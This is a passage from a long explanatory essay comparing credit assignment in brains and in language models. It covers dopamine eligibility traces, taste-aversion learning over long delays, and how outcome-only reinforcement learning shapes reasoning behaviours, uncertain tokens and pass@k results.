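4. The whole sequence ran 15 times, ten seconds apart. The spine's growth was the average at 40 and 50 minutes.

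Dopamine enlarged the spine only if it came 0.3 to 2 seconds after the glutamate, and the effect was greatest at 0.6 seconds. Dopamine that came one second too early, or five seconds after the pairing began, had no effect.

These delays are measured from the start of the one-second pairing. At 0.6 seconds the pairing was still under way, and at 2 seconds it had ended only one second earlier. Only dopamine at 0.6 and 1 second produced results significantly different from those without dopamine. When Yagishita measured the electrical strength of synapses instead of spine size, dopamine strengthened them at 0.6 seconds but not at 2 seconds. There is therefore good evidence that dopamine works just after the activity ends, but weaker evidence that it still works a second later.

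The thesis also traces the chemistry, which is more complicated than a single fading number. Dopamine acts through a messenger molecule, cAMP, which turns on an enzyme called PKA. In the thin outer branches of these neurons, other enzymes break down cAMP so quickly that dopamine alone has little effect. But when the neuron has just fired, the enzyme that makes cAMP is primed, and dopamine produces enough cAMP to activate PKA. PKA removes a brake on another enzyme, CaMKII, which makes the spine grow. PKA becomes active even in neighboring spines that received no glutamate, but CaMKII becomes active only in the spine that did. So the neuron's firing sets the time window, and the glutamate determines which synapse changes.

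### The same window in behavior

In *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022) looked for this limit in living mice. They played a half-second tone and put a drop of sweetened water on the mouse's mouth, so that it tasted the water immediately. Within about an hour, mice learned to lick at the tone if the water came 0, 0.5 or 1 second after the tone began. They didn't learn if it came at 2 seconds, or before the tone.

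Hearing the tone takes time, so the window might have arisen before the signal reached the nucleus accumbens. To check this, Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the tone with weak light stimulation of fibers running from the amygdala to the nucleus accumbens, and found the same window. Blocking CaMKII in the nucleus accumbens prevented learning about the tone, but blocking it in the prefrontal cortex did not. Both results closely link the behavior to the synapses that Yagishita studied.

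The limit at 2 seconds is less certain, because the groups were small. In a related test, mice that heard a one-second tone with water at its end also failed to show significant learning, even though mice in the main experiment learned with a one-second delay. Mice can also learn over longer delays. Amo's mice, which had several sessions instead of one, learned to expect water three seconds after an odor began. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that in some tasks animals learn to approach a place despite delays of 10 to 60 seconds.

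### Longer windows in cortex and hippocampus

Synapses elsewhere stay changeable for longer. Gerstner and colleagues compare experiments by the time between the end of the paired activity and the third factor:

| Region | Third factor | Change | Works after | Fails after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens | Dopamine | Strengthening | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Cortex | Noradrenaline | Strengthening | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
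| Cortex | Serotonin | Weakening | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Hippocampus | Dopamine | Strengthening | 1 minute | 10 to 30 minutes |

The cortex thus seems to have separate traces for strengthening and weakening. In the hippocampal experiment, reported in Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen's *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, the output neuron fired just before its input arrived, which normally weakens a synapse. Dopamine strengthened the synapse instead, even when it came up to a minute late. But the dopamine lasted about ten minutes, much longer than the brief burst that follows a reward. Gerstner and colleagues suspect that this process has more to do with stabilizing memories than with assigning credit.

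In 2017, Katie Bittner and colleagues reported a faster kind of learning in the hippocampus, where some neurons fire when the animal is in a particular place. Such a neuron can acquire its place in a single trial when it produces a *plateau potential*, a long-lasting electrical event driven by calcium. In slices, synapses that had been active one or two seconds before a plateau became about three times as strong after only five pairings (or twice as strong, if the 200% in Gerstner's review refers to the final strength rather than the increase).

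Bittner and colleagues think the input alone leaves the trace. Gerstner and colleagues think the input must also raise the neuron's voltage, as the three-factor rule requires, so they predict that activity at one isolated synapse, which barely changes the voltage, would leave no trace even if a plateau followed a second later.

### How mice find the movement that releases dopamine

A trace that lasts a second or more marks many movements besides the one that led to the reward. Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, studied how mice learn which movement it was. They triggered dopamine release directly whenever a mouse happened to make a movement the researchers had chosen. They avoided levers and food because these restrict what an animal does and where.

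Each mouse explored an empty box with a wireless motion sensor on its head. Software divided the recording into 0.3-second pieces and sorted them into about 35 recurring movements, which differed in posture, turning and speed. When a mouse made the target movement, the software switched on a laser within about 50 milliseconds. In 15 mice with light-sensitive dopamine neurons, the laser stimulated those neurons for 0.6 seconds, which released roughly as much dopamine as a sugary drink did. Ten control mice had no light-sensitive dopamine neurons.

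The mice made the target movement significantly more often after only 10 to 15 stimulations. At first they also made similar movements more often and dissimilar ones less often. Over three daily sessions, many of the similar movements became less common again, and the target movement came to dominate. The software triggered the laser for a wrong movement only about once in 98,000 times, so faulty detection can't explain the early increase in similar movements.

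Timing mattered as well as similarity. Movements that tended to occur shortly before the target, even before training, were more likely to become more frequent. Tang and colleagues predicted how a movement's frequency would change better from similarity and timing together than from either alone. Transitions between movements also became more frequent early in training if they were typical of the 1.2 seconds before the laser or of the time while it was on, but not if they were typical of the time afterward. A general increase in activity would have affected transitions typical of the time after the laser too, so this pattern is good evidence for a trace.

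Tang and colleagues suggest that movements similar to the target become more frequent because they share neurons with it in the striatum, so dopamine strengthens some of the same synapses. They leave open how the repertoire narrows afterward. Under the three-factor rule, dopamine bursts alone can't narrow it, because a positive M never weakens a marked synapse. Either dopamine has to dip when a similar movement brings no stimulation, or the movements have to compete, so that strengthening the target makes the others less frequent.

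In a second experiment, a new group of mice had to make two movements in order. The laser came on when a mouse made the second movement after the first, whatever it did in between. Before training, the typical gap between the two movements ranged from 2 to 10 seconds across mice. Fourteen of the 15 mice learned the sequence, but those with longer gaps generally needed more sessions.

The slow learners first picked out the second movement, which came right before the dopamine. The gap between the two movements shrank, and once it was below about 2 to 4 seconds, the mice tended to start performing the sequence much more often. Only later did they pick out the first movement. This fits a short trace. With τ = 1 second, 14% of it remains after two seconds and 2% after four. The mice seem to have solved part of the problem by changing their behavior until the first movement came soon enough before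 the dopamine to get credit.

Bootstrapping could also have helped, if the first movement itself came to trigger dopamine release. Tang and colleagues measured dopamine only to calibrate the laser, so we can't tell from their data whether this happened. They also point out that a mouse in an empty box does far fewer things than one in the wild, which probably makes the search easier.

### Broadcasting across synapses, or across tokens

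The rule for training a language model has a similar form. With uniform outcome credit, and leaving out GRPO's corrections, one answer changes each weight w by

Δw = α × A × Σₜ ∂log π(yₜ)/∂w

The derivative measures how much a small increase in w would have raised the log-probability of token t, and A is the advantage shared by all the tokens. The sum of derivatives corresponds to the eligibility trace, and A corresponds to dopamine. Ronald Williams, who published this kind of rule in 1992, called the derivative the weight's "characteristic eligibility".

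Unlike a synaptic trace, the sum doesn't fade. A trace with a time constant of one second keeps about 0.005% of its strength after ten seconds, whereas uniform credit gives the first of 20,000 tokens the same weight as the last. A fading trace would have to retain 99.9965% of its strength from each token to the next for the first token to keep even half its credit. The trainer can avoid fading because it stores the whole answer and calculates the derivatives after grading. But uniform credit makes the baby's problem much worse, because every wrong step in a successful answer gets full credit.

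Language models have a large advantage over brains in *structural* credit assignment, working out how much each connection contributed to a given step. Suppose neuron H inhibits the neurons that make a rat press a lever. H is active, the rat presses anyway, and food arrives. Dopamine then strengthens the active inputs to H, although they made the press less likely. *Backpropagation*, which calculates the derivatives in a language model, works backward from the output and multiplies by the strength of each connection on the way. The connection from H is negative, so backpropagation would weaken H's excitatory inputs.

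An input to H would need a signal that reflected the strengths of connections farther along the path, and no known synapse receives such a signal. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network*, a modeling paper in *eLife*, points out that synapses in the cortex have no access to the strengths of synapses in the striatum. Backpropagation through time, which is used for networks with memory, also has to add up errors in reverse order after the events are over. Qian and colleagues trained their networks this way, so their results show that TD errors can teach useful states, but not that a brain could learn them by the same method.

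The brain may have approximations. In the *eLife* model, TD errors reach the cortical neurons through fixed random connections, and the network's own connections gradually come to match these well enough for learning. Gerstner and colleagues suggest that plateau potentials might carry an error specific to each neuron. They also consider a simpler explanation, that a broadcast signal triggers plateaus in some neurons by chance.

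Broadcast dopamine can also assign structural credit correctly on average. If H's activity varies from trial to trial, the rat presses less often and gets less food when H is active. When dopamine is measured relative to its average, H's inputs therefore weaken over many trials. Like uniform outcome credit, this method is noisy, but here the noise comes from sharing one signal among many synapses instead of many tokens.

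Training a language model on outcomes assigns credit exactly across its weights but very coarsely over time. Knowing how each weight affected a token doesn't show whether the token helped.

### Reaching beyond the trace

With τ = 1 second, an event 30 seconds before a reward keeps about one ten-trillionth of its trace. The animal therefore can't learn about that event directly from dopamine released at the reward, so some other mechanism has to link the two.

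Bootstrapping does so by producing errors between the event and the reward. If the forecast rises at several points along the way, dopamine at each point only has to reach back to the previous one. Gerstner and colleagues note that TD learning with separate states needs traces no longer than one step. Learning this way takes more trials, as in the 30-second wait described under position four. The *eLife* model learned to predict a reward 1.5 seconds after a cue without any eligibility traces, but its forecasts became less accurate as the delay grew to 3 seconds.

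A bridging cue can shorten the chain of bootstrapping to a single link. Suppose a dog trainer sounds a clicker the moment the dog sits, then takes several seconds to find a treat. If the click already predicts food, it can raise dopamine before the trace from sitting fades. The click is then a *conditioned reinforcer*, an event that reinforces behavior because it predicts reward. A cue that lasts through the whole delay can work more simply, because the neurons that respond to it are still active when the reward comes. Neurons that stay active after a brief cue ends would have the same effect.

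*Replay* repeats earlier activity closer in time to the reward. When a rat pauses after a run, place cells in its hippocampus often fire again in the same or reverse order, but many times faster. If replay compresses a ten-second run into half a second, the trace from the start of the run is at 61% when the replay ends, compared with 0.005% at the end of the actual run. For this to assign credit in the striatum, replay would have to reactivate the right synapses there, and dopamine would have to arrive at about the same time.

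The experiment proposed at the end of the previous section put 20 seconds between a first cue and the reward. With τ = 1 second, only about two billionths of the trace would remain by then, and even the cortical traces fail after ten seconds, so the gap rules out a direct effect on those synapses of dopamine released at the reward. But mice that learned without the burst at the second cue might have used replay or sustained activity, so the researcher would need to record from the hippocampus and cortex during the wait and after the reward.

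## How animals link a taste to illness hours later

A rat can learn to avoid a new food that made it ill hours after the meal, often from a single experience. Psychologists call this *conditioned taste aversion*, and it is hard to explain with theories in which credit passes back step by step.

With one-second states, a one-step TD learner would have to fall ill about 10,800 times before the error moved back three hours to the meal. Discounting would also shrink the illness's effect on earlier predictions. Even at γ = 0.9 per second, the higher of the two estimates from dopamine recordings, an illness half an hour away would have less than 10⁻⁸⁰ of its full weight. Synaptic traces fade far too soon to link the meal to the illness. Hour-long states would reduce the number of steps, but they would be useless for predicting water three seconds after an odor.

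### Taste goes with illness, light and sound with shock

The psychologist John Garcia discovered the effect in the 1950s while studying low doses of radiation. According to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015), the radiation seemed to do little except make rats drink less, and only in the radiation chamber, where they drank from plastic bottles. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste. When his team added saccharin to the water, the drop in drinking became much larger.

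Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether rats would learn to avoid any cue that came before harm. The rats licked a spout that gave saccharin-flavored water, and their licks also set off a light and a noise. Radiation or an injection of lithium then made some of the rats ill, while others got a shock to the feet. After several trials, the experimenters tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

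What the rats learned depended on the combination of cue and punishment. If tastes were just easier to learn about, the shocked rats would also have avoided the taste more, and if illness were just a worse punishment than shock, it would have worked better for both kinds of cue. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, and that one reviewer objected that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a punishment. His team repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as the cues and got the same result.

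The 1966 experiment had no control groups, which was a real weakness. Illness makes rats wary of new tastes for a while, and a shock briefly makes them wary of lights and sounds. Over repeated trials, this wariness could produce the same pattern even if the rats hadn't learned what caused the illness or the shock.

In 1981, Domjan and Van Miller ruled this out with a single training trial. Each rat's licks produced either a light or the taste of saccharin, and the rat then got lithium to make it ill, a shock or a harmless injection. The next day, the shocked rats got lithium and the rats that had been ill got a shock, so each group had experienced illness and shock. Four days later, the rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before a shock or a taste that had come before illness. They showed no sign of having learned the other two combinations. The study is convincing, though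 Domjan counts fewer than a dozen with the full design, against about 3,000 reports on taste aversion generally.

Rats show this selectivity without long experience of eating and illness. Domjan and a colleague found it in one-day-old pups, which learned to avoid a taste after illness and a texture after a shock.

### How long the delay can be

Also in 1966, Garcia, Ervin and Koelling gave rats saccharin and later injected them with apomorphine, a drug that made them ill. According to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning*, the rats developed an aversion to saccharin even when the injection came 75 minutes after the drink. Most researchers at the time believed that animals learned little or nothing over delays longer than a few seconds.

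Smith and Roll (1967), in *Trace conditioning with X-rays as an aversive stimulus*, tested how long X-rays could be delayed after a drink and still make rats avoid its taste. Spector (2019) describes the design in *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday*. Thirsty rats drank a new saccharin solution for 20 minutes. After a delay of 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours, they got about three minutes of X-rays. Control rats went through the same procedure with the X-rays off. A day later, each rat could choose between saccharin and water for 48 hours. Rats still avoided saccharin to some degree after a 12-hour delay, although the difference from the control group was only marginally significant. With sugar in place of saccharin, the longest delay that still led to avoidance was 6 hours.

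Motion sickness can also produce taste aversions over long delays, as radiation and poison do. In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, Green and Rachlin made rats sick by spinning them on a turntable, and the rats learned to avoid saccharin they had drunk up to 9 hours earlier. But Domjan notes that nobody has found learning over delays of 4 to 6 hours outside taste aversion. Taste aversion therefore shows that animals can assign credit across hours, but it doesn't show that they learn about lights and levers in the same way.

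### What carries the taste across the gap

Rats can learn to link a taste to later illness without an aftertaste, according to several studies cited by Kalat and Rozin (1973) in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*. They therefore reject, as a full explanation, the simplest account, which is that the taste lingers in the mouth or stomach and the real delay is short. Aftertaste also doesn't explain why rats given a familiar drink and a new one before poisoning mostly avoid the new one, even if they had the familiar one later and it should have left the stronger aftertaste.

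Sam Revusky proposed that the length of the delay matters less than what happens during it. In his theory, animals credit an outcome to the most recent event that could have caused it. A rat sees and hears many things between a light and a delayed shock, and it can link the shock to any of them instead of the light. But it easily links illness only to tastes, and probably smells. It may taste nothing else for hours before it gets sick, so it can still credit the illness to the last flavor.

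Revusky's theory explains long delays by the innate restriction alone, so it treats taste aversion as ordinary learning with few competing causes. Rozin and Kalat (1971) argued instead, in *Specific Hungers and Poison Avoidance as Adaptive Specializations of Learning*, that evolution had adapted the learning mechanism itself to choosing food.

Two findings suggest that Revusky's explanation is incomplete. Learning gets weaker with longer delays even when rats taste nothing in between. And the one-day-old pups linked a taste to illness when the injection came immediately after the taste, but formed no aversion when it came 30 or 90 minutes later. They already had the restriction on causes, but something else that long delays require had yet to develop.

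That something could be a memory trace that fades over hours. Kalat and Rozin proposed the opposite, that the rat remembers the taste perfectly well but gradually learns that it is safe, because time passes and nothing bad happens. Both ideas predict weaker aversions after longer delays. To separate them, Kalat and Rozin gave some rats the same new drink twice before a single poisoning:

| When the rat drank | Fading trace predicts | Learned safety predicts | Result |
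|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour before poisoning | Strong aversion | Strong aversion | Strongest aversion |
| 4 hours before | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Both times | At least as strong as half an hour | Weaker than half an hour | Weaker than half an hour, about the same as 4 hours |

They ran this experiment four times, using protein, sugar and salt solutions, with shorter delays for the salt. Each time, animals given the extra drink developed a weaker aversion than animals that drank only once, half an hour before poisoning.

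They also found that one earlier drink of a flavor, even three weeks before the poisoning, weakened the aversion rats later learned to it. They took this as evidence against a fading trace, since rats that remember a flavor for three weeks have hardly forgotten it after six hours. This argument is weaker than the two-drink experiment, because a brain could recognize a flavor for weeks and still lose, within hours, whatever allows illness to change its response to that flavor.

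Kalat and Rozin's results, including the two-drink result, fit either gradual learning about safety or a trace that is strong only for new flavors. In the second case, the first drink's trace would be weak after four hours, and the second drink would add little because the flavor was no longer new. Rats that drank twice would then avoid the flavor about as much as the four-hour rats did. Brain recordings have since provided evidence for a trace that depends on novelty.

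### Illness reactivates the flavor

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, tracked the same neurons in mice through drinking, illness and a later memory test. The mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some of them, while others had drunk it on four earlier days without harm. Thirty minutes after drinking it, they were given an injection of lithium chloride to make them ill. Two days later, the mice that had been new to the flavor strongly avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water.

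To find out where the brain connects flavor with illness, Zimmerman and colleagues mapped active neurons across the whole brain during the drink, the illness and the memory test. A group of regions in the amygdala stood out because they responded more to the new flavor than to the familiar one at all three stages. The difference was clearest in the central amygdala.

Hindbrain cells called CGRP neurons carry the illness signal to the central amygdala. When the researchers used light to activate these cells 30 minutes after the drink, mice formed an aversion without any injection, but again only if the flavor was new. Activating just the fibers that run to the central amygdala also produced an aversion. Shutting off those fibers during a real illness weakened the learning but didn't eliminate it, so other pathways must contribute.

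Zimmerman and colleagues considered three ways the brain could link a flavor to later illness. The flavor neurons might keep firing for the full 30 minutes. They might fall silent and reactivate when the illness begins. Or the illness might activate other neurons, which become part of the memory later.

They tested these possibilities with fine electrodes that recorded from about 138 central amygdala neurons per mouse. The new flavor activated 34% of the neurons and water activated 11%. In a separate experiment, a familiar flavor activated 17%. Nearly all the neurons became less active once the mouse stopped drinking, which rules out continuous firing. When the researchers then activated the CGRP neurons, the cells that had responded to the flavor fired again, while those that had responded to water barely changed. The mice were in a different box by then, so the surroundings couldn't have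 triggered the firing. Lithium had the same effect, except in mice without CGRP neurons.

The flavor neurons that the CGRP signal had activated most strongly responded more to the flavor two days later. Neurons with little or no CGRP input hardly changed. When mice got used to the flavor without becoming ill, the flavor neurons responded less, and the pattern of activity became more like the one for plain water.

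Reactivation makes the flavor neurons active together with the illness signal half an hour after the drink, so a synapse doesn't need a half-hour trace to connect them. But something still has to mark which neurons the illness should reactivate. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest PKA, one of the enzymes involved in dopamine's effect on dendritic spines. A new flavor sharply raised PKA activity in the central amygdala, while a familiar one had little effect. A trace that depends on novelty in this way would explain Kalat and Rozin's two-drink result. But the rise lasted only tens of seconds. Zimmerman and colleagues presume that it sets off slower changes that keep the neurons easy to excite, but they didn't measure those changes across the delay.

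Artificial activation shows that CGRP neurons can substitute for illness. It doesn't prove that reactivating the flavor neurons causes the learning, because the experimenters never blocked the reactivation while leaving the illness signal intact. Removing the CGRP neurons impaired both reactivation and learning, as would be expected if these cells simply signal illness. It is also unclear how precisely illness reactivates the neurons for a particular flavor, because the recordings compared one new flavor with water. A harder test would use two new flavors drunk hours apart. The delay was only half an hour, far below Smith and Roll's limit.

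Carter (2025), in a commentary for *Current Biology*, discusses a mechanism that could explain how animals learn despite the delay between meal and illness. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* suggests that the circuit is more complicated, reporting that some CGRP neurons respond to illness and others to drinking something pleasant. Silencing CGRP neurons only while the mouse drank prevented the later aversion. This supports the idea that the brain has to mark the flavor at the time of the meal, although the paper does not establish how these neurons contribute.

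### What a strong prior adds to one late outcome

Zimmerman and colleagues attribute this learning partly to "built-in priors". A *prior* is what a learner assumes before it sees the evidence, and an invented example shows how much it can contribute. Suppose a rat experienced 100 different things in the hours before it fell ill, and one of them was the cause. Without a prior, each has a 1% chance of being responsible. Now suppose only four of the 100 were flavors, three of them familiar. If the rat rules out everything except flavors, and treats a new food as having a 5% risk and a familiar one a 0.1% risk, the new food's share of the blame is

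0.05 / (0.05 + 3 × 0.001) = 94%

Picking out one of 100 equally likely causes takes about 6.6 bits of information. The rat learns from the illness itself only that something harmed it. Its evolved prior removes all but about 0.4 bits of the remaining uncertainty, so one illness can be enough. The rat looks back from the outcome, as under position four, but evolution has already narrowed the possible causes. It doesn't need a forecast that worsens step by step between the meal and the illness.

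This works only when the prior matches what actually causes illness. In most of these experiments, the rat wrongly linked its illness to harmless saccharin, when the real cause was X-rays, an injection or a turntable. Outside the laboratory, such a mistake usually makes an animal avoid one safe food, whereas failing to link illness to a poison could kill it. The restriction can also make animals miss cues other than taste, as Domjan and Miller's rats learned nothing when illness followed a light.

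### Does pretraining give a language model a similar prior?

A pretrained model also starts reinforcement learning with strong habits, and these limit what an outcome reward can change. Suppose the model is choosing between two next tokens, a and b, and writes a with probability p. Let Q(a) and Q(b) be its chances of reaching the right answer after each. The model gives each token a raw score, called a *logit*, before turning the scores into probabilities. Under uniform outcome credit, without GRPO's extra divisions, the average push on the logit for a is

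average push = p(1 − p) × [Q(a) − Q(b)]

The factor p(1 − p) depends only on p, the probability the model gives a choice. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Pretraining has already made much of the grammar and routine algebra in a solution nearly certain, so training hardly changes the probabilities of those tokens, even though they get the same credit as the others. Training therefore substantially changes far fewer steps than the number of tokens suggests, which is probably one reason outcome rewards work as well as they do on long solutions.

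The other factor, Q(a) − Q(b), is the effect of the choice on success. A rat starts with a good guess about the equivalent quantity for food and illness, but a language model trained only on outcomes has to learn it by trial and error. The next table shows how one failed attempt, with a credit of −0.5 per token, would affect four invented choices. The push on the chosen token's logit is −0.5 × (1 − p).

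| What the model wrote | p | Effect on success | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word that grammar all but required | 0.999 | None | −0.0005 |
| "So" instead of "hence" | 0.5 | None | −0.25 |
| A poor method instead of a good one | 0.5 | Large | −0.25 |
| A mistake it nearly always makes | 0.99 | Large | −0.005 |

When a reasoning model's answer is wrong, training on the outcome barely changes the words the model was already almost certain to write, but it penalizes a word like "so" as much as the choice of a poor method. A rat that learned this way would link its illness to a light as readily as to a taste. Over many attempts, the changes to "so" cancel out because the word appears in both right and wrong answers, while the penalties for the poor method add up. The model therefore needs repetition to learn to avoid the method, whereas a rat needs only one illness to learn to avoid a taste.

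Training barely changes the habitual mistake, because the model so seldom tries anything else. On average, training corrects it about 25 times more slowly than an equally harmful choice that the model makes half the time. In much the same way, a rat may not blame a familiar food for its illness, even when that food has gone bad. But the rat has eaten the food before without harm, which is some evidence that the food is safe. A model's confidence in a token shows only that the model tends to write that token in such a place, which may have little to do with whether the token helps.

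The rat has a prior about what causes illness, whereas outcome-only training is shaped by a model's prior about what to write. Pretraining also gives a model some knowledge of causes, since a reasoning model can often find the first mistake in a solution, but uniform credit doesn't use that knowledge. Language models that judge steps do use it, as does HCAPO, which estimates how likely an action is once the outcome is known. These methods are closer to what the rat does, and they can also confidently blame a harmless step, as the rat blames saccharin.

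## Which reasoning behaviors outcome-only reward amplifies

R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and the model began to recheck its own steps, although DeepSeek never scored the content of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* includes an example in which the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait" and goes back to the beginning.

To measure this change, DeepSeek asked three experts for words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and counted them throughout training. The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after update 8,000. Over the whole run, accuracy on the hardest of MATH's five levels rose from about 55% to 90%.

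These counts measure vocabulary, which is only a rough guide to reasoning. Longer answers contain more of every word, and the list includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at update 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped. The spike in "wait" came at about the same time, so the new limit may explain part of it.

Some models already reflect before any reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew 2,048 answers from a base model (one with pretraining only) to the hardest problems on the 2024 AIME. The correct solutions they picked out tended to be long and reflective, which shows that the base model can reason this way but not how often it does.

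### Why the same training helped one model more than another

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the same training to Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models with about 3 billion parameters each, and got very different results. The models played Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A right answer earned 1 point, and correct formatting earned a bonus of 0.1.

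Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 updates Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate around update 30.

To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviors in the answers:

- *Verification* is checking a result, for instance by comparing it with the target.
- *Backtracking* is dropping an approach that isn't working.
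- *Subgoal setting* is breaking a problem into smaller parts.
- *Backward chaining* is working back from the target to the starting numbers.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen used all four behaviors more often than both Llama and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen verified and backtracked more as its score rose, while Llama did little of either throughout training.

Gandhi and colleagues then tested whether these habits caused the difference. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed particular behaviors, fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of each kind, and repeated the reinforcement learning. These are the results for Llama:

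| What the examples contained | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No examples | About 30% |
| Backtracking, alone or with other behaviors | Large improvement |
| All four behaviors, with right and wrong answers | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| All four behaviors, with wrong answers only | Same as the row above |
| An empty chain of thought | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder text as long as a real solution | About 30–35% |

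The examples didn't need to contain right answers, because the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded only right answers. The examples changed what the model generated, and the rewards then strengthened whatever led to right answers. Extra length without these behaviors didn't help.

After priming with all four behaviors, training increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Trying combinations and checking them works well in Countdown, so other tasks may favor other behaviors.

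The experiment has limits. Every set of examples that taught a behavior included backtracking, so we can't tell whether the other three behaviors would have helped without it. A solution with a wrong answer can also contain many correct calculations. And Gandhi and colleagues used PPO with a critic, so their results are evidence about rewarding outcomes, and only indirectly about uniform credit. They found PPO more stable than GRPO, though they say performance was similar with other algorithms.

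After continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the four behaviors, Llama learned Countdown about as well as Qwen. The same amount of text with few of these behaviors led to little improvement.

The formula from the previous section helps explain why a model's starting habits matter so much. The average push toward a choice is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model makes that choice. If a model backtracks in 0.1% of the places where it could, the push is about 250 times weaker than if it backtracks in half of them. Pretraining determines which behaviors are common enough to strengthen, and the reward then selects among them.

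Late in training, Qwen stopped writing out why a combination failed and tried combinations one after another until it found the answer. The number of words that signal checking could therefore fall while the model still searches effectively.

### The few uncertain tokens that carry most of the gain

Most tokens in a solution offer the model little real choice. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the choice at each token by its *entropy*:

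H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain and about 0.69 if it is evenly split between two tokens. Of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving AIME problems, half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model was about 99.9% sure of the token. Only 20% were above 0.672, roughly a 60–40 choice between two tokens. The highest-entropy tokens included "wait", "however" and "suppose", while the lowest-entropy ones completed words, formulas or pieces of code.

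Wang and colleagues then trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, the GRPO variant, and compared updating on every token with updating on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

| Model size | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| 14 billion | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
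| 32 billion | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training the smallest model on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. Wang and colleagues also tried a Llama model, but its AIME scores were so low that they consider that result less convincing.

The p(1 − p) factor predicts that near-certain tokens contribute little to learning, but not that ignoring them would add 11 points. Wang and colleagues think that updating only the uncertain tokens keeps the model exploring for longer. The gain might also come from removing noise. Occasionally a model writes a one-in-a-thousand token where it was almost certain to write something else, and uniform credit then pushes that token up or down with nearly full force. Leaving out low-entropy positions removes those pushes, but nobody has tested whether that accounts for the gain.

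This method still gives every selected token in an answer the same credit. It limits learning to those tokens but doesn't identify which choices helped. High entropy means only that the model spread its probability over several tokens, and the choice among them may not matter, as with "so" and "hence" in the previous section.

The base model also determines where most of the choices occur. After 1,360 training steps, about 87% of the most uncertain positions were the same as in the 14-billion-parameter base model. Training mostly changed what the model did at existing decision points.

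### Does training add anything the base model couldn't do?

Yue and colleagues argue that outcome-only reward, at least with current methods, doesn't teach a model to solve problems its base model couldn't. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and that after training it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, training raises the average from 6% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each, training lowers it from about 96% to 50%.

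Yue and colleagues found that models trained with outcome-only reward did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but makes it lose some rare solutions. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could extend the range of problems a model solved.

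Uniform credit probably isn't the main cause of this narrowing, because Yue and colleagues found only small differences among six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO with a critic.

With enough attempts, however, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also accurate and complete. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each one several times.

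The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its DAPO-trained version on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is the better evidence because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva.

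Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the reasoning themselves. Among the hardest problems the base model solved, it produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 grade-school problems and five of six AIME problems, excluding one unclear AIME case. These checks are more trustworthy than a small model's verdicts but cover very few competition problems.

The judge Wen and colleagues used may also be biased. It was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it might mark down the base model's shorter solutions for skipping steps, and judging each solution several times wouldn't correct that. Wen and colleagues did check some of the hardest cases by hand and found the judge fairly reliable.

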